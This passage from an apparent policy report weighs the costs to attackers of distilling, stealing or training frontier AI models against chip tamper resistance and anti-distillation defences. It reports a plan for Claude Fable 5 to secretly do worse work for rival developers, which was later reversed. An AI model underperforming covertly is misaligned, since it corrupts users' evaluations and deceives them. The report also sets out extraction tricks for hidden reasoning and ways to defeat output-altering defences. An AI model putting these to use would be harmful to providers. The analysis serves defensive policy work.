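| Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, all output | $40 | $6 million | $16 million |
| The same, but with hidden reasoning | $144 | $22 million | $58 million |

The last row includes the cost of reasoning that the customer pays for but never sees. Artificial Analysis paid $815 for reasoning and $313 for answers when it tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to figures that Willison reproduces. At that ratio, each visible token costs 3.6 times the list price.

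Discounts could lower the cost. Anthropic has charged half price for batch processing, and resellers charge a fraction of the official price. The Alibaba campaign was larger than the two Lambert counted, with 28.8 million exchanges. At his number of tokens per exchange and $40 per million tokens, it would have cost $12 million to $29 million.

A distiller who wants a narrow skill can use far fewer tokens. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that many would cost $160,000 at $40 per million. If the recipe works the first time, training a student with 32 billion weights would take the 106,000 H100-hours estimated earlier, which would cost about $212,000 at the Olmo 3 developers' price of $2 per hour. If the distiller needed as many experiments as those developers did, training would cost $2.8 million. The whole project would therefore cost between $0.4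 million and $3 million.

Someone who wants a much larger student model can start from Kimi K3. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. For a model that took 10^26 operations to pre-train, 1% is about 1.1 million H100-hours, or $2.2 million.

A developer that wants to keep releasing competitive models pays much more. In roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute and Z.ai spent $216 million. Epoch AI reports that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn about $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so 200 of them would cost $20 million to $40 million. Adding $6 million to $58 million for tokens brings the total to about $170 million to $310 million a year, of which tokens are only 4–18%. This total is probably low for late 2026, since the compute figures are more than a year old.

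Distillation also takes time. Epoch AI supposes that a new training run might take three months, while frontier models keep improving. A distilled model may therefore lag its teacher by almost as much time as free models already do. Distillation may not be worth even its modest cost to an attacker who wants general ability and can download a free model instead.

### Do distillers need advanced chips?

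Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. But the provider's chips generate the teacher's answers, and training a student to imitate those answers takes few chips. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight that the model uses on that token. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, so training a student like it on all 400 billion tokens would take about 9 × 10^22 operations. At a quarter of their top speed, 256 H100s could do that in 16 days for about $200,000.

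Reinforcement learning, pre-training and experiments need far more chips. At $2 per H100-hour, MiniMax's R&D budget would pay for about 8,000 H100s running all year, and Z.ai's for about 12,000. Petrie's off-switch design is meant for about that scale, so chip controls could seriously restrict developers of this size. Anthropic's claim is therefore reasonable for the companies it accused, but not for a small group that wants one skill.

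Lambert thinks it is "way easier" to get access to a forbidden model than to smuggle tens of thousands of chips and set them up. Prices support this, since the $16 million that 400 billion tokens might cost would buy only 320 GB300s, at an assumed $50,000 for each chip and its share of a server. That is under 2% of the 19,000 needed for a frontier training run. A distiller can also pay as it goes, while a large cluster requires a big commitment in advance.

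Chips are still necessary even when models are easier to access. Lambert argues that restricting chip sales would have far more impact than trying to restrict distillation. On policy, he is closer to Anthropic than their disagreement about distillation suggests.

### Paying for a theft

The budgets RAND assigns to a single operation range from $1,000 for an amateur to $1 billion for a leading state's top priorities. If each attempt costs C and succeeds with probability q, a successful theft costs C/q on average.

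RAND's experts scored how likely an attacker was to complete each kind of step, such as stealing a password or bribing an employee, against a victim with only basic security. RAND doesn't estimate q for a whole theft, which combines several steps. If a theft takes four steps, all four succeed 13% of the time when each works 60% of the time, and 52% of the time when each works 85% of the time. A range of 10–50% for q therefore seems reasonable for a capable state, though q could be lower against a well-defended laboratory.

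At those odds, a standard state operation with a $10 million budget costs $20 million to $100 million per success. The extra cost to the state may be much lower. In RAND's example, a flaw in the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, so a state that used it against 20 targets would spend $25,000 on each.

A top-priority operation costs far more, at $1 billion per attempt, or $2 billion per success if half the attempts work. Few states could pay for many of these. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. That budget would cover dozens of $10 million operations, but a single top-priority operation would exceed it.

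Criminal groups are in a much worse position than states. If a group spent $1 million on each attempt and succeeded 1% of the time against a laboratory prepared for such groups, each successful theft would cost $100 million on average. A group with $5 million could make five attempts and would have about a 5% chance of success, so downloading a free model makes much more sense.

Even a state needs a good reason to pay for theft instead of waiting for a free model to catch up. If the free model lags the frontier by four months, a $20 million theft is worthwhile only if the frontier model is worth at least $5 million a month more than the free one. A $100 million theft requires a difference of at least $25 million a month. An intelligence agency might value the frontier model that highly during a crisis, or if the laboratory had never released it.

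The thief also has to pay for hardware, which can cost far more than the theft:

| Use of a stolen top model | GB300s needed | Cost at $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Small team | 8 | $400,000 |
| 10,000 agents at once | 620–3,100 | $31–155 million |
| Chatbot with 100 million daily users | 72,000–360,000 | $3.6–18 billion |

### Paying to break chips

Nobody has built a chip with Petrie's security blocks, so any estimate of the cost of breaking one is rough and speculative. Disabling most of the blocks on a chip would take thousands of precise edits with a focused ion beam, and Petrie says that the most common of these machines are too coarse for the tiny features of advanced chips. If a suitable machine costs $200 an hour to run and each edit takes ten minutes, disabling 5,000 blocks would take 833 hours and cost about $167,000 per chip. Unlocking 10,000 chips within a year would require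 about 950 machines running day and night.

An attacker would much rather find a flaw that works on every chip. If the Chrome example is a guide, a simple flaw might cost $500,000 to find, though one in a well-designed chip could cost far more. Another option is to steal the private key that signs the licences, which would cost a state $20 million to $100 million if it is about as hard as stealing model weights.

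| Method | Fixed cost | Cost per chip if unlocking 10,000 | Cost per chip if unlocking 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the licence check | $0.5–100 million (assumed) | $50–10,000 | $5–1,000 |
| Stolen signing key | $20–100 million (assumed) | $2,000–10,000 | $200–1,000 |
| Editing circuits | Small by comparison | $167,000 | $167,000 |

Even at 10,000 chips, the most expensive method costs more than 3,000 times as much as the cheapest. Making circuit editing harder does nothing to stop an attacker who can steal the key, and the states best at stealing weights are probably also best at stealing keys. Petrie's proposals for protecting the keys would therefore raise the cost of tampering more than adding more blocks would.

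Unlocking the chips may still be a small part of the total cost. The 19,000 GB300s for a final training run would cost $950 million. Research might add $200 million, about what Z.ai spent on R&D compute excluding its final runs. The attacker would then have spent $1.15 billion before breaking any controls, and may still end up behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, excluding its final runs.

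### Four goals compared

The table's figures are for a capable state. The last column gives the most the state would pay to break chips before another route became cheaper.

| Goal | Cheapest route | Cost | Residual compute | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's frontier capability for a small team | Theft | $20–100 million, plus chips | 8 GB300s | Zero |
| The same for 100 million daily users | Theft | $20–100 million, plus chips | 72,000–360,000 GB300s | Zero if the rules restrict only training; $50,000–100,000 a chip if the chips are locked |
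| Staying a few months behind the frontier | Download | Chips only | 8 GB300s for a small team | Zero for training |
| Overtaking the frontier | Original research, helped by theft or distillation | About $5 billion a year in compute | At least 54,000 GB300s for a year | Up to $50,000 a chip while ungoverned H100s are plentiful; up to $100,000 afterwards |

For the small team, theft costs less than breaking chips. Even if the chips and the tampering were free, the $200 million of research would cost at least twice as much as the theft. The team would need eight chips to run the stolen model, but this doesn't change the result because it could buy older ones without controls.

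To use AI at national scale, the state needs many chips whichever route it takes. Rules that restrict only training wouldn't stop it from running a stolen model on governed chips. If the chips are locked, it will compare the cost of unlocking them with the price of ungoverned chips that do the same work.

In the formula, A is then the cost of that ungoverned capacity. Suppose a smuggled GB300 without controls costs $100,000. A state that already owns a locked GB300 would pay up to $100,000 to unlock it, or up to $50,000 if it first had to buy the locked chip for $50,000. If no ungoverned GB300s were for sale, the state would have to use older chips such as H100s, and it takes about 25 of those to do the agent work of one GB300. At an assumed $20,000 for each H100 and its share of a server, the most a state would pay to unlock a GB300 it already owns would rise to $500,000.

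Staying a few months behind costs nothing only while somebody publishes a good model. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. If developers stopped publishing good models, a state could steal a new one every four months for $60 million to $300 million a year, or distil for about $170 million to $310 million. The cost ranges overlap, but distilling would also require the equivalent of 8,000 to 12,000 H100s, so a state that can steal models would probably prefer to do that. The ceiling for training would stay at zero for a state that has to buy its chips.

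Copying is not a full alternative to breaking chips for a developer that wants to overtake the frontier. Epoch AI argues that replicating others' innovations and training on their outputs mainly help a developer catch up, and that it needs better algorithms and data of its own to have a chance to lead. Lambert points out that a student model can surpass its teacher, since Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus model that had helped to train it, but Anthropic owned both models and had full access to the teacher.

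The estimate of 54,000 chips is based on one frontier training run and OpenAI's 2024 ratio of experiments to final runs. For training, a GB300 replaces only about 2.5 H100s, which would cost $50,000 in total. As long as a state can get enough H100s, it would therefore pay up to $50,000 to unlock each governed chip it already owns, but would gain nothing by buying governed chips and paying to unlock them. If it can't get enough ungoverned chips of any kind, the only limit on what it would pay is how much leading in AI is worth to it.

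### What would change the ranking

The small team's choice depends most on the cost of theft. In the first row below, a theft costs $100 million and the state has to buy all 19,000 chips.

| Case | Cost of training before any tampering | Cost of theft | Ceiling per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1.15 billion | $100 million | Zero |
| The state already owns the chips and pays $5,000 each to run them | $295 million | $100 million | Zero |
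| Training needs a third as many chips | $517 million | $100 million | Zero |
| The state owns the chips and theft is harder | $295 million | $500 million | $11,000 |
| Theft takes a top-priority operation | $1.15 billion | $2 billion | $45,000 |
| The same, and the state owns the chips | $295 million | $2 billion | $90,000 |
| Theft takes a top-priority operation, but training takes $4.5 billion of research | $5.45 billion | $2 billion | Zero |

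For a state that must buy chips, breaking them is cheaper than a $10 million operation only if the operation succeeds less than 1% of the time. For a state that already owns the chips, the threshold is about 3.4%. These figures assume that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one harder. A laboratory that catches an intruder will probably improve its defences, so the cost of repeated attempts rises faster than C/q.

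Better algorithms change the ranking less than one might expect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that past algorithmic progress was equivalent to roughly tripling compute each year, so the third row uses a third as many chips. But a state that waited a year to train today's frontier model more cheaply could probably have downloaded an equally good one after four months.

The price of chips also matters little in the starting case. If chips cost $30,000 each, training would cost $770 million before any tampering, down from $1.15 billion but still far more than the theft. Research costs matter more, because an attacker who needs a frontier developer's research budget would choose theft even if it cost $2 billion.

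If teacher tokens cost ten times as much, the price of 400 billion tokens would rise from $16 million to $160 million, which a major developer that spends $200 million a year on compute could still afford. The price of the 4 billion tokens needed for a narrow skill would rise from $160,000 to $1.6 million, which could matter to a small group.

Of the attackers compared here, tamper resistance may matter most against Petrie's clandestine $1 billion project. The project is not a state, so it may be unable to carry out a state-level theft at any price. If it had to buy 19,000 chips and pay for research, it would run out of money before unlocking any of them. If it already had the chips, it would have about $705 million left for tampering, or $37,000 a chip. Protection that cost more than that to defeat would stop the project from training a frontier model, and it would have to rely on models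 it could download or distil.

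## Can better defences against theft and distillation make stronger chips worthwhile?

Better defences against theft and distillation can make stronger chips worthwhile, because an attacker who loses a cheap way to get a model has more reason to train one on broken chips. In the ceiling formula, A is the cost of whichever alternative is cheapest:

A = min(theft, distillation, other routes)

Suppose theft costs $450 million and distillation $520 million, while the chips and research for training cost $400 million, as in the earlier invented example. The useful ceiling on tampering costs is then $50 million, because above that theft is cheaper. If better security raises the cost of theft to $600 million, distillation becomes the cheaper alternative, and the ceiling rises only to $120 million. Raising the cost of theft from $520 million to $600 million therefore adds nothing to the value of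 stronger chips.

The ceiling also stays at zero until the cheapest alternative costs more than chips and research together. By the previous section's estimates, a capable state would spend $20 million to $100 million on a theft, and $295 million on training before any tampering, even if it already owned the chips. Theft would have to become roughly 3 to 15 times as expensive before tamper resistance affected that state's choice. Making theft harder is still worthwhile apart from its effect on the value of stronger chips.

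No AI company's defences can stop an attacker from downloading a free model. But if the developers of free models depend on distillation, blocking it would leave those models further behind the frontier. For an attacker who gains $1 million a month from frontier access, an increase in the lag from four months to six would raise the maximum value of a stolen copy from $4 million to $6 million.

### Spotting the accounts

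CNAS sorts the clues to distillation into four kinds: what the prompts contain, who the customer is, where the requests come from, and how the customer behaves over time. Resellers can disguise the last three by buying accounts, rerouting traffic and mixing in ordinary customers' requests. Prompts are harder to disguise because the model has to read them.

Anthropic built classifiers that look for suspicious prompts and for accounts acting together. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt, according to Xu Chao's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Bans raise distillers' costs but may not stop them. CNAS found that one reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its normal operating expenses.

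Developers also can't see all the requests to their models. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the model's developer. Amazon could look for distillation itself, but it has less reason to, because its business doesn't depend on any one developer staying ahead.

Identity checks have similar gaps. Anthropic tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the three routes fraudsters had exploited most. But routing services such as OpenRouter send many customers' requests under their own credentials and spread them across several providers. These services could identify the customer, but CNAS says they have no obligation to do so. A distiller can also run free routing software on its own machines, which leaves no routing company to ask for the distiller's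 identity.

### Hiding the reasoning

The defence with the best evidence is replacing a model's full reasoning traces with summaries. According to Xu, Anthropic found that a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, while a student trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The share of the gain that summaries removed depends on the student's score before distillation. It was about 42% if the student started at 60%, but only 21% if it started at 40%.

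Summaries therefore still teach a student a good deal. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also found that students gained some ability from commercial models' summaries. It cites a method that trains a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from summaries and answers. Distillers can also get round the defence by asking for the reasoning afterwards. Anthropic caught DeepSeek's accounts giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to imagine and write out the steps behind it.

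Anthropic has since made such extraction harder. Distillers had drawn out hidden reasoning by editing the history of a conversation. Xu reports that API accounts (which let software send requests to the model) created after 31 August 2026 can't do this with Anthropic's newest models. Older Claude models can't read the newer ones' reasoning. A classifier also blocks requests to translate the reasoning into another language or copy it between special tags.

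In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that these measures had reduced the amount of data that distillers harvested by about 90–99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This is a large improvement, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and distillers can still train on the answers.

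The effect on the ceiling depends on how much data the attacker needs. Lambert estimated 150 billion to 400 billion tokens for the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns. A 90% cut across that whole total would leave 15 billion to 40 billion, several times the roughly 4 billion that were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 billion to 4 billion. Anthropic's measures could therefore seriously hinder a developer that wants broad ability while still allowing one to distil a narrow skill.

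### Altering the answers

A provider can also alter its model's answers so that they remain useful to readers but make poor training data. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines this goal as reducing the student model's accuracy by more than a large margin δ while reducing the teacher's by no more than a small margin ε.

Allouah and colleagues treat the problem as a game. Let v be the amount that training on a particular answer would help the student. The provider's best defence is to make valuable answers less likely:

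released probability ∝ original probability × e^(−λv)

A larger λ means a stronger defence. The student's best response is to give valuable answers more weight in training:

weight in training ∝ released probability × e^(ηv)

Substituting the first expression into the second gives

weight in training ∝ original probability × e^((η−λ)v)

If the distiller can make η equal to λ, the defence cancels out. In practice it cancels only partly, because neither side knows v exactly and the student can't learn from answers it never receives. Even so, in tests on mathematics problems, students that reweighted the answers were roughly 50% more accurate than those that trained on all of them equally.

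*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* examines one such method, antidistillation sampling, which makes the teacher favour words expected to harm a student. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report that it reduced the student's accuracy by about 40%, but also caused a 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy that few paying customers would accept. The altered answers often contained repetitive passages, and deleting these before training significantly improved the student.

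Other alterations may be harder to remove. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a method that changes the style of the reasoning, and a paraphrasing program failed to undo the damage to the student model. But the paper notes that most studies assume a naive distiller. The companies accused of the largest campaigns have skilled researchers who could clean their data or select the best of it. Libon and colleagues warn that an overrated defence could do more harm than having no defence, because it could discourage better ones.

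Some providers already use such methods. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, which showed that Anthropic's servers silently added descriptions of made-up tools to some sessions. A student model trained on those sessions might learn to use tools that don't exist.

### Sharing warnings between companies

Companies that share warnings can recognise a campaign that a distiller has split between them. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. CNAS finds that uncertainty about US competition and privacy law slows such sharing. It wants the government to confirm that companies may exchange information that doesn't reveal the content of requests.

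CNAS also proposes a shared database of hashes, which are short codes computed from suspicious prompts. Two companies could then discover that they had received the same prompt without showing it to each other. But an ordinary hash changes completely if the distiller changes one word, so the companies would need codes that also match similar prompts, which would make false matches more likely.

Congress is considering a bill that would have NIST, the US standards agency, develop guidance against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). This modest help could be most useful to smaller providers. Without it, Anthropic's success against distillers might just send them to providers with weaker defences, and the cost of distillation would then depend on the least protected model that is good enough for their purposes.

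### What ordinary users pay

Xu reports that Anthropic's classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. If one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifier catches 90% of them, then in a million requests it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag up to 999, so about half the flagged requests could be legitimate. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged customers for blocked requests, including those it blocks by mistake.

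Some developers also had to update their software when Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing conversation histories. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for customers to see how a model reached its answer. Allouah and colleagues found that two methods of altering answers took about 1.6 and 2.9 times the teacher model's normal generation time. A provider could apply them only to suspicious accounts, but it would first have to identify those accounts correctly.

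Hidden alterations are especially unpopular with researchers. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would secretly do worse work for people developing competing models. Willison quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI Brief's *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (2026) reports that researchers objected that secret changes could corrupt their evaluations, and that Anthropic apologised and promised to pass such requests visibly to an older model. AI Brief describes the target as distillation, but in the announcement Willison quotes, Anthropic said the measures against distillation were visible all along.

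Providers also lose revenue when they block distillers. Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from them. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, each trillion tokens would be worth roughly $11 million to $40 million, depending on the mix of input and output.

### Withholding the model

A developer can stop outsiders from distilling a model directly by not letting them use it, because distillation requires the model's outputs. But the weights are still on the developer's servers, and someone could steal them. Theft then becomes the main alternative to training for anyone who wants that model, so the cost of theft largely determines the point beyond which making chips harder to break stops being useful.

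Withholding a model may make theft somewhat harder, since the developer can keep it on fewer machines and away from the public internet. But it also makes the weights more valuable to attackers, who can no longer buy the model's answers or wait for a rival to distil it. A developer that uses the model for its own research must still give staff access. An intruder who can't reach the weights might steal saved outputs and train a student model on them.

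Some of the withheld model's ability may still reach outsiders. Developers often use their strongest models to teach the smaller ones they sell, so anyone who distils a smaller model also copies some of the stronger model's skills. Withholding a model completely also means giving up all the revenue from selling it, so most developers are unlikely to do it for long.

### The proposed law and sanctions

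Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), on 15 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. It was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that carrying out the bill would cost about $35 million from 2026 to 2031.

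According to CNAS, the bill would have the State Department regularly assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible. Officials would have to decide whether to add each of them to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, and the president could freeze their assets. As of October 2026, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

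Listing a company might not stop it from buying a model's answers, because the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat model access as an item under export control, as CNAS explains. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate that access. CNAS also recommends an emergency order barring US providers from serving named companies, with full financial sanctions if the distillation continued.

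IAPS suggests using a 2022 law that requires the president to impose at least five of twelve possible sanctions on those responsible for trade-secret theft. It acknowledges that treating a model's combined outputs as a trade secret would be a new interpretation of the law.

IAPS argues that detection without penalties won't deter distillers, because the expected cost is trivial compared with what they gain. Sanctions could change this for a company with a lot to lose. As a hypothetical example, a 20% chance of sanctions that cost the company $1 billion would add $200 million to the expected cost of distillation, far more than the tokens cost. The threat of sanctions would do little to deter a small clandestine group or a military laboratory that already expects to be sanctioned.

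Critics object that the bill's definition of distillation relies too heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Taiwanese news article (Ho Ying-chen, 2026). These terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. Researchers who study a model's safety, or train an open model on its answers, might breach them without deceiving anyone. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that the common methods of adversarial distillation all have harmless uses.

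The critics propose a narrower test that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and that explicitly protects open-source work and safety research. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list. These changes would meet most of the objections and still cover the campaigns that Anthropic described. Publishing the evidence seems particularly important because the US agencies' September advisory gave inconsistent dates for DeepSeek's alleged distillation.

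### One enclosure for weights and rules

Some hardware can protect weights and enforce rules at the same time. In confidential computing, a chip processes data inside a protected area, or enclave, that even the computer's administrator can't read:

1. The chip computes a code that identifies the software it has loaded, and signs it with a secret key built into the chip.
2. The model's developer checks the signature and the code, then sends the key that decrypts the weights.
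3. The chip decrypts the weights inside the enclave, so someone who copies the file from the computer's disk gets only encrypted data.

A regulator could use the same signed code to check that a chip is running software that enforces a rule. This is part of the case for Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, whose tamper-resistant enclosure would protect the weights as well as the rules. A stronger enclosure would make both theft and tampering harder.

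But the two uses face different attackers. A thief usually attacks a chip in someone else's guarded building and may have only minutes alone with it, whereas an owner who wants to evade a rule can take the chip to a laboratory and work on it for months. A thief may also need to break only one chip, because with its signing key they could make an ordinary computer pose as a genuine chip and request the key to the weights. The developer can reduce this risk by sending keys only to chips that it knows are in its own data centres.

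A high fixed cost, F, therefore matters most for protecting weights, while stopping large-scale training also requires a high cost per chip, v. Petrie's off-switch design is meant to make v high, but it wouldn't protect weights. A chip would need both kinds of protection to serve both aims well.

Current chips offer little protection against anyone who has physical possession of them, and replacing them with chips in stronger enclosures would take years. Even a strong enclosure wouldn't stop distillation, because a model's answers have to leave the chip to reach the customer.

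### Where the next dollar does most

The following budget example uses invented figures throughout. An attacker wants one frontier model, and can steal it for $150 million, distil a good enough copy for $300 million, or train one on broken chips for $450 million. Of the last figure, $400 million pays for chips and research and $50 million for tampering. Defenders want to make the attacker's cheapest route as expensive as possible. Each $1 million they spend has one of these effects:

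- **Weight security** adds $5 million to the cost of theft.
- **Access checks** add $2 million to the cost of distillation.
- **Tamper resistance** adds $10 million to the cost of breaking chips.

| Total spent | Best use of the next dollar | Cost of the attacker's cheapest route |
|---|---|---|
| $0–30 million | All on weight security | Rises from $150 million to $300 million |
| $30–135 million | 29% on weight security, 71% on access checks | Rises from $300 million to $450 million |
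| Over $135 million | 25% on weight security, 62.5% on access checks, 12.5% on tamper resistance | Rises by $10 million for every $8 million spent |

Defenders should spend their first $135 million on defences against theft and distillation, even though tamper resistance has by far the best return per dollar. If they had only $60 million and spent it all on tamper resistance, breaking chips would cost $1.05 billion, but the attacker would still steal the model for $150 million. If they instead divided the $60 million as the table recommends, the attacker's cheapest route would cost about $343 million.

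Stronger chips become worthwhile sooner if the developer withholds the model, because that rules out distillation. Defenders then need to spend only $60 million on weight security before theft costs as much as breaking chips. After that, a third of each further dollar should go to tamper resistance.

Stronger chip hardware can be worth funding before ordinary weight security if it also protects the weights. Suppose each $1 million spent on a stronger enclosure adds $10 million to the cost of breaking chips and $6 million to the cost of theft. The first dollar should then go to the enclosure, because it adds more to the cost of theft than a dollar spent on ordinary weight security. If each $1 million added only $3 million to the cost of theft, weight security would still come first.

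Against a company that wants to serve millions of customers on locked chips, defenders should usually spend first on tamper resistance, because the company has to unlock those chips even if it steals or distils the model. None of the three defences would help against an attacker who would be content with a free model. Real returns would also shrink as defenders used up the easiest improvements, so they would have to keep recalculating where to spend.

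No single defender controls the whole security budget. AI companies pay for weight security and access checks, while chip makers and their customers pay for tamper resistance. A government that requires stronger chips can't count on AI companies to improve their models' security to match unless it also requires or funds those improvements.
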